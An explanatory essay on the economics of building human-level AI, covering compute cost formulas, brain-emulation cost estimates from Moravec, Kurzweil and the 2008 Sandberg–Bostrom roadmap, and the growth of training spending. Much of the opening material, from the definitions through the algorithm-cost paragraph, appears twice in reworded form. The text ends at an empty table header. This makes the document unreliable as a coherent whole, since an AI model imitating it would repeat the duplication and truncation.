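# Is human-level AI too expensive to build? Cost estimates, narrow alternatives and spending on frontier systems since 2008

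## What does "too expensive to build" mean?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a system, or a set of systems, that can do nearly all the mental work people are paid to do, about as well as they do it. Much of the dispute over whether anyone will build it is about whether scientists have the right methods or will find them. The cost argument, in its simplest form, is that even with the right methods, human-level AI would cost too much to build or run, and cheaper special-purpose software would take its customers first.

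Four claims sit inside that argument, and each can fail while the others stand:

- developing the system would cost more than anyone can pay;
- the finished system would cost more to run than people cost to employ;
- narrow tools would take the market first;
- the builder could not earn the money back.

The claim that human-level AI is too expensive to develop depends on both the cost and the money available. According to The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, another tenfold rise in computing would take hundreds of billions of dollars of extra hardware. The essay quotes the analysts at SemiAnalysis, who wrote, "This is not practical." Such a judgment can go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, or tenfold about every seventeen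 months. If that pace held after 2023, a developer has since made the tenfold increase, so either more money was available or the increase cost less than the essay supposed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the gap between that figure and the essay's may be due to accounting, since hardware that a company buys once can serve many projects.

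Even if a system can be built, it may cost more per hour to run than a human worker's wage. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets the threshold at $25 an hour for most human work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a looser name for roughly the same goal as human-level AI. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that a machine need not do a job better if it does it much more cheaply.

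A narrow tool is software built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A general system is one model that serves many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most companies have little use for general systems, because competent data scientists don't use a sophisticated model where a simple one will do, and software with few tasks is easier to test. But human-level AI can be a set of systems, so narrow tools that together covered nearly all paid mental work would be human-level AI. The claim about narrow tools therefore works only if they take most of the money while leaving much of the work undone.

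Whether a system would earn back its cost is a separate question, because a rich enough builder can pay for one that never does. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled a leading developer with a fast-growing budget against a rival who spends a fixed $1,000. The leader's advantage in predicting text first grows, then shrinks, which would make it harder to charge for a lead. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) concludes that training compute is growing faster than a profit-maximising firm would choose under most of its assumptions about demand. The exception is a market where the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality. The forum post gives a reason to think such markets exist. The best search engine earns vastly more than the second best, so a small advantage in quality can be worth a lot.

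### The definition sets the price

The definition of human-level AI at the start of this section doesn't include cost, so a machine that matched a person but cost ten billion dollars a year to run would qualify. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, used that figure to separate two meanings that are often confused: human-level at any cost, and human-level at human cost. The first matters for how the public would react or whether a machine might seize resources, but only the second matters for jobs and economic growth. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought that the expensive version could plausibly come years before the affordable one and should be much less exciting economically.

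AI Impacts declined to guess how many years the wait would last. Few computer applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short wait. But some did, and an early system might also be very slow.

Other definitions of human-level AI include cost. The surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 asked about machines that accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Under that wording, a system that costs more than its human equivalent doesn't qualify, whatever it can do, so running cost becomes part of the test rather than an economic objection. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording sets no price limit, and it is also easier to satisfy because it covers most work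 rather than every task.

A cost requirement can greatly lower a forecast for human-level AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered a forecasting contest whose organisers specified AI that does nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less", and they ruled out "expensive superhuman AGI" in advance. Their forecast multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, and comes to 0.4% by 2043. One of these is a 16% chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour. Without that factor, the product rises to about 2.5%. Another is a 60% chance that cheap and capable robots arrive, which is unnecessary if human-level AI only has to do mental work. Removing that factor as well brings the figure above 4%, about ten times the original forecast. That is still low, and most of the remaining factors concern algorithms, chip supply, regulation and war.

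The cost of human-level AI also depends on how many skills the definition covers. AI Impacts observed that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would be far better than people at many of them, as computers already are at arithmetic. A developer who aims for "at least human on everything" therefore also pays for much ability beyond the human level. The qualifier "nearly all" could reduce the cost, since the last few occupations may be the most expensive to automate.

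### What computing costs

Most cost estimates begin with computing, because researchers can count it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine does each second. Epoch AI explains in a guide to a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, while FLOP/s measures the power of the hardware that does it.

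Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model. The final training run is the run that produces the released model; it leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts. Development cost takes in those too, along with staff and data. For computing alone, the formula is short:

**compute cost = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar**

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, provides numbers for an example. A chip that does about 10^15 FLOP/s costs around $40,000. Running non-stop for a year, it does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar of its purchase price. If a training run needs 10^26 FLOP and must finish within a year, the developer needs $100 million worth of chips. If the chips last four years, the run uses a quarter of their useful life, so its amortised cost (the share of the purchase price that falls on this one project) is $25 million. If the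 chips manage only 40% of their rated speed, the run needs two and a half times as many, and the two figures rise to $250 million and $62.5 million. The same run can therefore have several correct prices, differing by a factor of four or more, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Chips are only part of the cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that staff and AI chips each cost tens of millions of dollars for major models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Other server components made up 15–22% of the total, the network that links the machines 9–13%, and energy only 2–6%.

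Development is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the result. Running cost, which the industry also calls inference cost, recurs with every task. If development costs D, each task costs r to run, and the system does N tasks over its life, then the average cost per task is D/N + r. A development bill of $1 billion adds a dollar to each of a billion tasks, or a tenth of a cent to each of a trillion. Heavy use can reduce D/N almost to zero but does not reduce r, so a system can be cheap to develop relative to its market and still too expensive to run, or the reverse. The formula for compute cost applies to both development and running, with the FLOP for one task replacing the FLOP for training when calculating running cost.

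Three things independently affect the result of that formula. One is hardware prices, which affect the denominator. Estimates of the yearly growth in computing per dollar are similar: 1.37 times in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, 1.4 in Gundlach and colleagues, and about 1.49 in a fit by Epoch AI, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. These estimates are not fully independent, since the 1.37 comes from an Epoch dashboard. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but does roughly 200 times as much computing, which works out to about 37 times as much per dollar.

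Better algorithms reduce the top of the fraction because they need fewer FLOP for the same result. Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of 2.8 times a year. Combined with their figure for hardware, that cuts the cost of a fixed level of ability to about a quarter each year. If both rates held for five years, a project that costs $1 trillion today would cost about $1.1 billion. I would not rely on that number, because researchers measured the gain in algorithms on existing language models, and nobody knows how many FLOP human-level AI needs.

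## What does "too expensive to build" mean?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a system or set of systems that can do nearly all paid mental work about as well as people do. Much of the dispute over whether anyone will build it is about science, namely whether the right methods exist and, if not, whether anyone will find them. In its simplest form, the cost argument is that even if the methods were known, human-level AI would cost too much to build or run, and its potential customers would already be using cheaper special-purpose software.

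Four claims sit inside that argument, and each can fail while the others stand:

- developing the system would cost more than anyone can pay;
- the finished system would cost more to run than people cost to employ;
- narrow tools would take the market first;
- the builder could not earn the money back.

The claim that human-level AI is too expensive to develop compares the cost of development with the money available. Another tenfold rise in computing would take hundreds of billions of dollars of extra hardware, according to The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, which quotes the analysts at SemiAnalysis: "This is not practical." Such a claim can become outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold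 a year, or tenfold about every seventeen months. If that pace held after 2023, a developer has since made the tenfold increase, so either more money was available or the cost was lower than the essay supposed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the gap between this figure and the essay's may be due to accounting, since a company can use the same hardware for many projects.

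A system can also be too expensive if running it costs more per hour than paying a person to do the same work. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets the threshold at $25 an hour for most human work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for roughly the same goal as human-level AI. Quality also matters. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that a machine need not do a job better if it does it much more cheaply.

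A narrow tool is software built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A general system is one model that serves many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most companies have little use for general systems, because no competent data scientist uses a sophisticated model where a simple one will do, and software with few tasks is easier to test. But human-level AI can be a set of systems, so narrow tools that covered nearly all paid mental work would together be human-level AI. The claim about narrow tools therefore holds only if they take most of the money while leaving much of the work undone.

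Whether the builder makes a profit is a separate question, because a rich enough buyer can pay for a system that never earns back its cost. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled a leading developer with a fast-growing budget against a rival who spends a fixed $1,000. The leader's advantage in predicting text first grows, then shrinks, which would make it harder to charge for a lead. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) concludes that training compute is growing faster than a profit-maximising firm would choose under most of its assumptions about demand. The exception is a market where the price customers will pay shows only slightly diminishing returns to quality. The forum post gives a reason to think such markets exist, which is that the best search engine earns far more than the second best, so a small edge can be worth a lot.

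### The definition sets the price

The opening definition of human-level AI sets no limit on cost, so a machine that matched a person but cost ten billion dollars a year to run would qualify. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, used that figure to distinguish two meanings that people often confuse, human-level at any cost and human-level at human cost. The first matters for how the public would react or whether a machine might seize resources, while the second is the relevant one for jobs and economic growth. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought that the expensive version could plausibly come years before the affordable one and should be much less exciting economically.

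AI Impacts declined to guess how many years the wait would be. Few computer applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short wait, but some did, and an early system might also be very slow.

Other definitions include cost. The surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 asked about machines that accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that costs more than its human equivalent doesn't meet that definition, whatever it can do, so running cost becomes part of the test rather than a separate economic objection. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording sets no price limit, and "most" is an easier standard to meet than "every".

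A forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders shows how much a cost requirement can affect the estimated chance of human-level AI. They wrote it for a contest about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less", and they excluded in advance what they called "expensive superhuman AGI". They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, and got a 0.4% chance by 2043. One of the ten, at 16%, is the chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour. Without that factor, the result is about 2.5%. Another, at 60%, is the chance that cheap and capable robots arrive, which mental work does not need. Leaving that out as well raises the result above 4%. This calculation is rough, because the remaining probabilities would shift a little too, but it suggests that the two choices of definition change the forecast about tenfold.

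The cost also depends on how many skills the machine must have. AI Impacts observed that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would be far better than people at many of them, as computers already are at arithmetic. A developer who aims for "at least human on everything" therefore also pays for much that exceeds human ability. Requiring only "nearly all" occupations reduces this burden somewhat, since the last few to be automated may be the most expensive.

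### What computing costs

Most cost estimates begin with computing, because researchers can count it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine does each second. Epoch AI explains in a guide to a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, while FLOP/s measures the power of the hardware.

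Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model. The final training run is the run that produces the released model; it leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts. Development cost takes in those too, along with staff and data. For computing alone, the formula is short:

compute cost = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar

Numbers from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, show how legitimate cost estimates for the same training run can differ tenfold. A chip that does about 10^15 FLOP/s costs around $40,000. Running non-stop for a year, it does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 10^18 FLOP for each dollar of its purchase price. If a training run needs 10^26 FLOP and must finish within a year, the developer needs $100 million worth of chips. If the chips last four years, the run uses a quarter of their useful life, so its amortised cost (the share of the purchase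 price that falls on this one project) is $25 million. If the chips run at only 40% of their rated speed, the developer needs two and a half times as many, which raises the purchase price to $250 million and the amortised cost to $62.5 million.

Chips are also only part of the cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that staff and AI chips each cost tens of millions of dollars for major models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Other server components made up 15–22% of the total, the network linking the machines 9–13%, and energy only 2–6%.

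Development is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once no matter how many people use the system. Running cost, which the industry also calls inference cost, recurs with every task. If development costs D, each task costs r to run, and the system does N tasks over its life, the average cost per task is D/N + r. A development cost of $1 billion adds $1 per task over a billion tasks, or a tenth of a cent per task over a trillion. Heavy use can shrink the development cost per task almost to nothing, but it doesn't reduce r. A system can therefore be cheap to develop relative to its market but too expensive to run, or cheap to run but too expensive to develop.

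Hardware prices, algorithms and budgets each separately affect whether a system is too expensive to build. Hardware prices affect how much computing a dollar buys. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.4, and a fit by Epoch AI gives about 1.49, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. These estimates are close but not fully independent, since the 1.37 comes from an Epoch dashboard. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but does roughly 200 times as much computing, so it provides about 37 times the computing per dollar.

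Better algorithms reduce the top of the fraction, the number of FLOP needed for a given result. Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of 2.8 times a year. Combined with their figure for hardware, that cuts the cost of a fixed level of ability to about a quarter each year. If both rates held for five years, a project that costs $1 trillion today would cost about $1.1 billion. This is an illustration and a poor forecast, because researchers measured the gain on existing language models and nobody knows how many FLOP human-level AI needs.

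Budgets, which are not part of the fraction, determine how high a cost someone will accept. Gundlach and colleagues divide a fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.4 to account for hardware improvements, and find that spending grows 3.57 times a year. Spending cannot grow that fast for long, because a run that costs $100 million would cost about $34 trillion after ten years, roughly the yearly output of the United States. Cottier and colleagues, who priced the runs themselves, found slower growth of 2.4 times a year, which would still raise the cost to about $630 billion. Cotra's forecast accounts for this limit by capping spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Once a budget reaches its ceiling, cheaper hardware and better algorithms can still make a fixed goal affordable, but it takes longer.

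### When does a project go ahead?

A project goes ahead when some actor expects to gain more than it spends and can lay hands on the money. Write p for the chance of success, B for the benefit if it succeeds, C for the full cost and M for the most the actor can raise. The condition is then

p × B > C, and C ≤ M

If an attempt costs $100 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the benefit of success has to exceed $1 trillion for the attempt to be worthwhile. That benefit can include things other than revenue, such as military strength or prestige for a government. Only one actor has to be willing, even if most firms would decline. The threshold is somewhat too high for a company that can sell what it makes along the way, because a failed attempt may still leave a useful product.

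The versions of the cost argument concern different parts of this. The claim about development is that C is larger than M for everybody. High running costs and competition from narrow tools both reduce B. The claim about returns concerns the whole first inequality, and it has a weakness as a prediction because investors act on the p and B they believe in. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that the scale of AI investment is justified by the belief that it will, or at least might, lead to something like superintelligence. Investors who are wrong to believe this will lose money, but the system may still get built.

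Human-level AI could therefore be expensive and still likely to be built. To argue from its price that it is unlikely, a sceptic also has to estimate how large the benefit would be and how much the richest potential funder could spend, and specify the date by which it would have to be built.

Two particle colliders show that cost can be a poor guide to whether a project gets built. The estimated cost of the American Superconducting Super Collider rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in June 1993, according to *Federal Research* (1993) by the GAO, Congress's auditors. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) recounts that Congress cancelled the project that October, after about $2 billion had been spent. The Large Hadron Collider in Switzerland was built for 6.51 billion Swiss francs by CERN's count, which includes staff and the laboratory's share of the detectors. That is about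 $5.7 billion at the rounded exchange rate in CERN's *Cost comparisons*, slightly more than the original estimate for the American collider.

GAO expected the Swiss collider to have a third of the size and energy of the American one. The United States could have raised $11 billion for the larger machine, but its legislators stopped thinking it was worth it. Price was only part of the problem, since Riordan also blames a project too large for the physicists to manage. GAO estimated in testimony that tight yearly budgets added $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion to the cost by stretching out construction. The goal outlived the cancellation, which left the Large Hadron Collider as the only candidate for a new high-energy machine, according to CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled*.

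## What was human-level AI expected to cost around 2008?

In 2008 nobody had a design for human-level AI whose cost could be estimated. Researchers who wanted a figure used the human brain, the only working example, as their guide. They estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to match it, then used price trends to work out when someone could afford that computer. The first step was less certain than the second. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) collected published estimates of the brain's computing power that ranged from about 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second.

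### A brain for $1,000

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) made one of the lower estimates, about 10^14 instructions per second. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each one, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. Moravec multiplied that figure by 100,000 because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

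Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that computing power. The check is weak because it works only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and Moravec's only argument for that fraction was that it seemed plausible. His estimate also assumed very efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons without copying each one.

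By this measure, the best supercomputers of 1998, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were within a factor of a hundred of the brain. Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI. He asked why anyone would use such a scarce and expensive machine to make a single "ersatz-human" when there were already plenty of real people to hire. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

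That price makes sense for a machine that replaces one worker. But Moravec pointed out that a large computer at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, could train a program once and copy it into any number of robots. At his prices such a computer would cost about $1 million, spread across all the robots. This weakens his case for waiting, because an expensive machine can be worth buying if what it learns can be copied.

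The inventor Ray Kurzweil started from a higher figure than Moravec. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* that computing per dollar was doubling every year. At that pace, computing per dollar grows a hundredfold in less than seven years, so he and Moravec gave similar dates even though Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times Moravec's.

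According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil also estimated that the world spent more than $100 billion a year on computing, and he expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. His forecast covered all computers, and he didn't claim that anyone would spend that much on one AI system.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap came out of a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where they both worked. The workshop was about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves like the original. The engineers would need to know the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes, but not how those parts produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this gave emulation a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was.

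The roadmap describes eleven levels of detail, from conventional AI programs at level 1 to quantum interactions between molecules at level 11. Nobody knew which level would be enough. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6 because most participants chose them, so its dates depend on an expert guess.

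The computing demand at each level is the number of parts, times the operations needed to update one part, times the number of updates per second. Level 5 divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments and tracks the electrical state of each. If updating a compartment takes 1,000 operations and happens 10,000 times a second, the computer needs 10^22 FLOP/s to keep pace with a living brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom then estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing. They used price trends in which computing per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

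| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s needed | Ordinary computer, $1 million | Supercomputer, year in the roadmap | Supercomputer, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4 | Firing and connections of single neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | Electrical state inside neurons | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
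| 6 | Level 5 plus chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The last column is there because the roadmap's supercomputer years don't fit their heading of $1 million. Sandberg and Bostrom took their starting price from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that in 2008 became the first to reach a petaflop (10^15 FLOP/s). They put its cost at about $100 million and its speed at 1.026 petaflops. (A footnote gives 1.7, which was probably its theoretical peak.) With a budget of $1 million, their formula gives dates seven or eight years later than the published ones, which match a budget of about $100 million, the price of Roadrunner.

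The roadmap's adjustment for a $1 billion "Manhattan project" shows the mistake most clearly. The roadmap subtracts 11.1 years from its supercomputer dates for such a project, which would move level 4 from 2019 to 2008. But at Roadrunner's price, $1 billion in 2008 would have bought about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the 10^18 that level 4 requires. Even 10^18 may be too low, because the roadmap's inputs for level 4 (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10^19.

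Even with these errors corrected, the supercomputer date of 2041 is consistent with Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. The trend for ordinary computers gives 2068, which is too late.

A bigger doubt is whether the trends could last that long. The roadmap cites a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main obstacle for massively parallel machines and their speed to end up between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s, enough for a level 4 emulation but not for level 5. DeBenedictis also thought that a dollar a year, covering running costs and a share of the purchase price, could eventually buy 5 to 8 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, level 4 would cost $125,000 to $200,000 a year, roughly a professional's salary, and level 5 more than $1 billion.

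### The cost of scanning

The roadmap's dates are for a computer that can do enough arithmetic. They leave out the cost of scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, paying the researchers and supplying the electricity. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out the simulated body and surroundings that an emulation would need, with better reason, because these take only a tiny fraction of the computing. But they named computing power and funding for large automated scanning facilities as two of the things most likely to hold emulation back.

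Later estimates suggest that scanning a brain could cost far more than the computer to simulate it. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, who led a long report on brain emulation, estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI runs on. At the $40,000 per chip in *GATE*'s example, they would cost $800 million. Scanning a first human brain to map its connections would cost about $100 billion, more than a hundred times as much as the chips, if a mouse-brain estimate scales up in proportion to size.

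Estimates of scanning costs can also change quickly. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust put the cost of mapping a mouse brain at $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the traced neurons by hand. By 2026 Schons saw a way to do the whole job for about $100 million, because new software and staining methods could remove most of the manual work. He expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars and to arrive by the late 2040s, though he allows that the date could be off by 20 to 50 years.

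Counting FLOP/s can also understate how much hardware is needed. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of a real brain's speed. The chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. The model was also crude, with a fifth to a tenth as many connections per neuron as a real brain and a wiring pattern inferred from an MRI scan. The roadmap noted that memory access was speeding up only tenfold every 18.9 years, far more slowly than arithmetic, but its dates for when enough processing power would be available don't take this into account.

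### How much would anyone pay?

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to replace the roadmap's single dates with a range of probabilities. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it randomly chose the level of detail required, the future price of computing, the time needed to develop scanning and neuroscience, and the money available for the computer. Emulation arrived when the last requirement was met.

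In Sandberg's model, each simulated project had between $1 million and $1 billion to spend on its computer, with each tenfold step equally likely, so half had less than about $32 million. The upper limit stayed the same however large the expected benefit. Projects in 2060 had no more money on average than projects in 2020, even if animal emulations had by then shown that success was close. Sandberg suggested replacing the range with real data on research funding. He set no budget for scanning and ignored the cost of energy, although some of his scenarios needed more electricity than the world was producing.

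Sandberg thought that an emulation would begin to compete with human workers at about $1 million, the bottom of the range. Spread over four years of non-stop running, that is about $29 an hour before electricity, close to the $25 threshold that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later chose.

The range looked high compared with the funding available to brain and AI researchers at the time. Around the time of the roadmap, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave IBM $4.9 million for work on a brain-like computer. The roadmap assumed that an emulation project could probably use one of the world's 500 fastest computers, worth perhaps $10 million, and share the cost with other users. But $1 billion was modest for big science, since the Large Hadron Collider cost more than five times as much.

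Among the futures in which emulation arrived, it did so by 2064 in half and before 2040 in only 2.4%. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg warned that the inputs were "the author's own guesses", and the results change a lot with the method. When he replaced his curve for computing prices, which sped up and later levelled off, with a plain exponential, the median arrival date moved from 2064 to 2115.

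The budget has less effect on the date than that. At the roadmap's rates, ten times as much money makes the computer affordable 3.7 to 6.4 years sooner, so moving from the bottom to the top of Sandberg's budget range brings the date forward by 11 to 19 years. A high cost delays emulation but rules it out only if computing stops getting cheaper too soon, which happened in 20% of Sandberg's main scenarios and in 51% when he used a different set of historical prices.

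### Would software come last?

Hardware forecasts are little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive if nobody knows what software to run. Kurzweil acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that software was the more controversial part of his forecast. At the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck.

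Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined an argument from Moravec and others that computers will cheaply exceed the brain's power within a few decades, that human-level software will probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The step about software is the doubtful one. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally dramatic gain in machine intelligence.

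They thought the reason might be that AI depends on rare insights that must come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve as much as a thousand people working for ten years, who can build on each other's results. If so, a bigger budget doesn't speed up the work much, and neither a hardware price nor a research budget is enough to predict when it will be done.

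Software delays give hardware time to get cheaper. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level system will use about all the computing its builders can afford, and they won't be able to run many copies. If software is the last obstacle, computers will by then be far more powerful than one system needs, so the builders can run many copies at once. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. Expecting the science to take until the end of the century therefore weakens the case that the finished system will be too expensive to run, unless computing stops getting cheaper first.

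The history of language models only partly supports each side. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues use, better algorithms contribute twice as much each year as cheaper hardware. That supports Shulman and Sandberg's view that software matters more than chip prices. But algorithms improved steadily, without a long wait for a missing insight, and developers were also spending much more on computing at the time. Moravec's claim that AI improves as researchers get more computing power has also held up fairly well, except that much of the extra power came from larger budgets.

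### What happened to prices and budgets

Computing did get much cheaper. Grace (2015) found that a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, while an extrapolation of Moravec's curve gave about $1. Ten years later, *GATE*'s price of $40,000 for 10^15 FLOP/s works out to 25 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The roadmap's formulas for 2025 give about 1.6 billion for ordinary computers and 400 billion for supercomputers, so *GATE*'s figure is about sixteen times better than the cautious trend and sixteen times worse than the optimistic one. It overstates the improvement, because it leaves out the cost of everything but the chip and because AI chips reach such speeds by doing less precise arithmetic than the benchmark used in 2008.

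At *GATE*'s price, the chips for one brain would cost:

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Original expectation | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,000 in the 2020s | $4,000 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 around 2023 | $400,000 |
| Roadmap, level 4 | 10^18 | $1 million between 2026 and 2042 | $40 million |
| Roadmap, level 5 | 10^22 | $1 million between 2041 and 2068 | $400 billion |
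| Roadmap, level 6 | 10^25 | $1 million between 2052 and 2087 | $400 trillion |

If one of Moravec's instructions counts as one FLOP, which is only roughly right, his price forecast was off by a factor of about four and Kurzweil's by about 400. Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing power is needed to match the brain. If Moravec's estimate is right, brain-level hardware is already cheap, but if level 6 is necessary, it costs more than the world could pay.

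The forecasters were further off about budgets. Moravec allowed $1,000 for a machine, and the roadmap used $1 million for its main dates. Both based their forecasts on when sufficient hardware would fall to that price. Sandberg varied the budget but did not model it as growing over time. Spending on training has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, according to Cottier and colleagues, much faster than computing has become cheaper.

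Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is still within Sandberg's range. But his range was for buying a computer outright, so the price of the hardware is a fairer comparison. At *GATE*'s price, a developer would need about $1.3 billion worth of chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. That is above Sandberg's range. If the hardware cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year for three more years, it would reach about $18 billion.

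Most of this money pays for training, which the early estimates hardly considered. Moravec, Kurzweil and the roadmap priced a computer that could run one mind, whereas a language model has to be trained before it can be run. Sandberg and Bostrom did foresee that large investors might join in, but thought they would first want solid demonstrations and a plausible path to profit. Language models gave investors a working product to judge while human-level AI was still a goal, and building them didn't require emulating a brain.

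## How much has the cost of training a frontier system risen since 2008?

A frontier system is among the most capable or compute-intensive AI systems at the time of its release. Computing for the most expensive final training runs cost about $200,000 in 2016 and about $490 million in 2025. There are fewer estimates for earlier years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 notable systems, but the oldest is a 2009 experiment in training neural networks on graphics chips, so it gives no estimate for 2008.

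Most rows in the table below come from a list of 59 models that Epoch AI maintains, which Cottier and Rahman introduced in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models* (2024). The figure for GPT-4.5 is a rougher estimate from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Costs for 2009 and 2012 are in 2020 dollars, and those from the list are in 2023 dollars.

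| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost | Estimator | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
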